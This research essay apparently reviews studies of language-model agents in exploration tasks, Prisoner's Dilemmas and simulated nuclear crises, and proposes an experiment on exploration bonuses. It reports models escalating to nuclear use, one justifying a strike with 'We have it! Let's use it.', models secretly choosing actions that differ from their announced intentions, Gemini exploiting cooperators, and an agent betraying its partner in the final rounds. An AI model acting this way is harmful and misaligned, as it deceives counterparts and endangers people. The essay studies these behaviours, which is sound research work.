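Newer and larger models don't all err in the same direction. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory where an agent could take 60 measurements. Each measurement was noisy, so the agent had to choose between trying a new candidate and re-testing a promising one. Simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements for re-tests in the main version of the task. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to the scripts at 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose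 its winner based on one lucky reading. All five made worse final choices than the simplest script.

The three models that re-tested most thought of few new candidates. In a version based on real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in the whole campaign. These models re-tested less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own past results made little difference. So a model that rarely thinks of new actions may still choose them from a list, which matters because developers usually give agents a list of available tools and actions.

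None of these tasks contains a second party. The nearest evidence on provocation comes from repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 100-round games, in which Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, unlike UCB1, tended not to defect first. But those models are several generations old, and their opponents defected at random, which left little time to observe uninterrupted cooperation. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran a larger tournament in 2025 and found that behavior varied by developer. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, while Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, so curiosity isn't needed to explain Gemini's behavior.

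### Language models in simulated crises

War games provide the most alarming evidence of provocative behaviour. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario that began without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated later. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the neutral scenario, they made up 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." The other models' reasons were mostly deterrence or the advantage of striking first.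 According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used more recent models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

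| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 didn't choose all-out war in either of its two cases. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a move with a more severe one, and it did this to two of GPT-5.2's moves that were already extreme. The models' written reasoning repeatedly mentioned credibility, the danger of looking weak, and opportunities that might not come back. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

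*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts.

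### Why these runs do not show exploration

An agent may escalate to find out how its rival will react, because it already expects to gain, or because its training texts include many generals who escalate. The move looks the same in each case, so a high rate of escalation can't establish that the agent has an exploration bonus. Several details of these studies are evidence against one.

In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, the model answers one question and is never told what happened next, so it can't use its answer to explore. The models still recommended nuclear options in up to 23% of cases.

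Payne's games did offer something to learn from exploring. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. If UCB1 tried the 30 options in random order, its chance of missing all eight concessions in the first 15 turns would be about 1 in 900. Optimistic exploration doesn't inherently favor hostile moves over friendly ones, so a novelty bonus should have led to at least a few concessions. Few strategists consider surrender promising, however, and the models could still have been optimistic about only the moves they considered promising.

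The effect of deadlines is harder to reconcile with exploration of any kind. Information is worth less when there is less time to use it, so an agent that escalated in order to learn should do so early and stop as the end approaches. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and some of its most extreme moves came in the final turns. That is how a player behaves when it is about to lose and has nothing left to protect. (The deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.)

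Researchers have proposed other explanations, and some have tested them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, much less has been written on how to end a war or accept a defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. The explanation is plausible, but neither group reports an experiment that changes the training texts and observes the result.

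League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation. In their own war game, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one side received extra weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the dispute escalated to nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

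The language of the prompt also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis with the same history and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The models had the same information about their opponent in both languages, so curiosity about the opponent can't explain the difference.

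The referee may also contribute to escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways such games can go wrong, because language models often write the consequences of each move as well as the moves themselves. In the war game of Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences of every model's moves.

Only one of these experiments comes close to testing exploration. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the 2024 war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowered the average escalation score by 38%, and reducing it almost to zero lowered the score by 48%. Randomness is a crude form of exploration, as in ε-greedy, but these results don't show that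 exploration caused about half of the escalation. Random choices raise this score almost automatically, because a peaceful action subtracts 2 points and a nuclear strike adds 60. Raising the temperature also doesn't make a model explore optimistically, since it doesn't favour actions the model knows little about. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57%, with the temperature still at 1.

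The simulated crises are therefore a good reason to keep language models away from nuclear decisions, but not evidence that optimistic exploration makes AI agents provoke their rivals.

### When the language model is the one that retaliates

Suppliers will increasingly use AI agents too, and how those agents react determines how much a probe costs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this with agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. Two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce, and each unit became less profitable as total production rose. If both play selfishly, each produces 5 units and earns a profit of 25. The two agents gradually cut production to 3.75 units each, and each earned 28.1.

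In round six, the researchers made one agent's opponent raise its production to 5.625, the most profitable betrayal. Without retaliation, this gives the opponent a profit of 31.6 and the agent 21.1. The agent retaliated by producing 5, which cuts the opponent's profit to 24.6. In round seven, the researchers made the opponent reduce its production to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call this tit-for-tat with forgiveness.

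If other agents behave like this, a single probe does little lasting harm. The test is encouraging but small. We don't know whether the agent would have forgiven a second betrayal, or whether returning to 3.75 would have been enough to end the first dispute, because the opponent went well below its fair share before the agent forgave it. The agent also didn't give up profit to retaliate, since producing 5 earned it more than staying at 3.75 would have. Its instructions may have influenced the retaliation too. In a related game, the prompt for cooperative play included an instruction to punish exploitation in the next round.

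In a run of the same experiments without interference, one agent made the first provocation for reasons unrelated to exploration. It raised its production in round nine of ten and played purely for its own profit in the last round, when the other side could no longer respond. Yao and colleagues report that agents with a long horizon tended to explore conservatively during the rest of the game.

### An experiment that could answer the question

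To find out whether a bonus causes provocation, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the bonus from *Outcome-based Exploration* and one with *c* set to zero. Both copies would then play long Prisoner's Dilemmas against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator, without knowing which they faced. The main result would be the share of games in which each copy defects before its opponent.

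All three opponents cooperate until that moment, so the share should be about the same against each in a copy's first game. If the copies keep their memories between games, researchers could also see whether playing against grim trigger once makes them more careful with the next partner.

The earlier findings suggest several precautions. The two moves need meaningless names, because words like "betray" would influence the choice. The copies shouldn't know which round is the last. The payoffs should be positive in half the games and negative in the other half. Each copy should play about 200 games, the number needed to detect a rise in first defections from 10% to 20%. Some of the war games above had ten runs per condition. The experiment should also use several pairs of copies, since two training runs can produce different models by chance.

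The model might defect first more often only because the bonus made it better at spotting a profitable move. Researchers could check this by lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. A player who knows the payoffs would then have nothing to gain by defecting first, so a copy that still does so more often than its twin is probably defecting because the move is untried.

Two additions would show where the danger comes from. A third copy could keep an active bonus while it plays, as *OLIVIA* does. Half of the training could use opponents that remember earlier episodes, to test whether restarts without consequences make a model careless. Later rounds could replace the scripted opponents with language models. Researchers could measure how strongly these models retaliate as *SODE* (2026) does, by how much less often a model cooperates after being exploited than after mutual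 cooperation. To study the aftermath, they could use the design from *From Apology to Action* (2026), which fixes the outcome of one round and then lets both agents apologize and offer compensation before the next.

If the copy with the active bonus provoked its partners but the copy that had only trained with one did not, developers could solve the problem by switching the bonus off before deployment. If both copies provoked their partners, developers would have to change the training.
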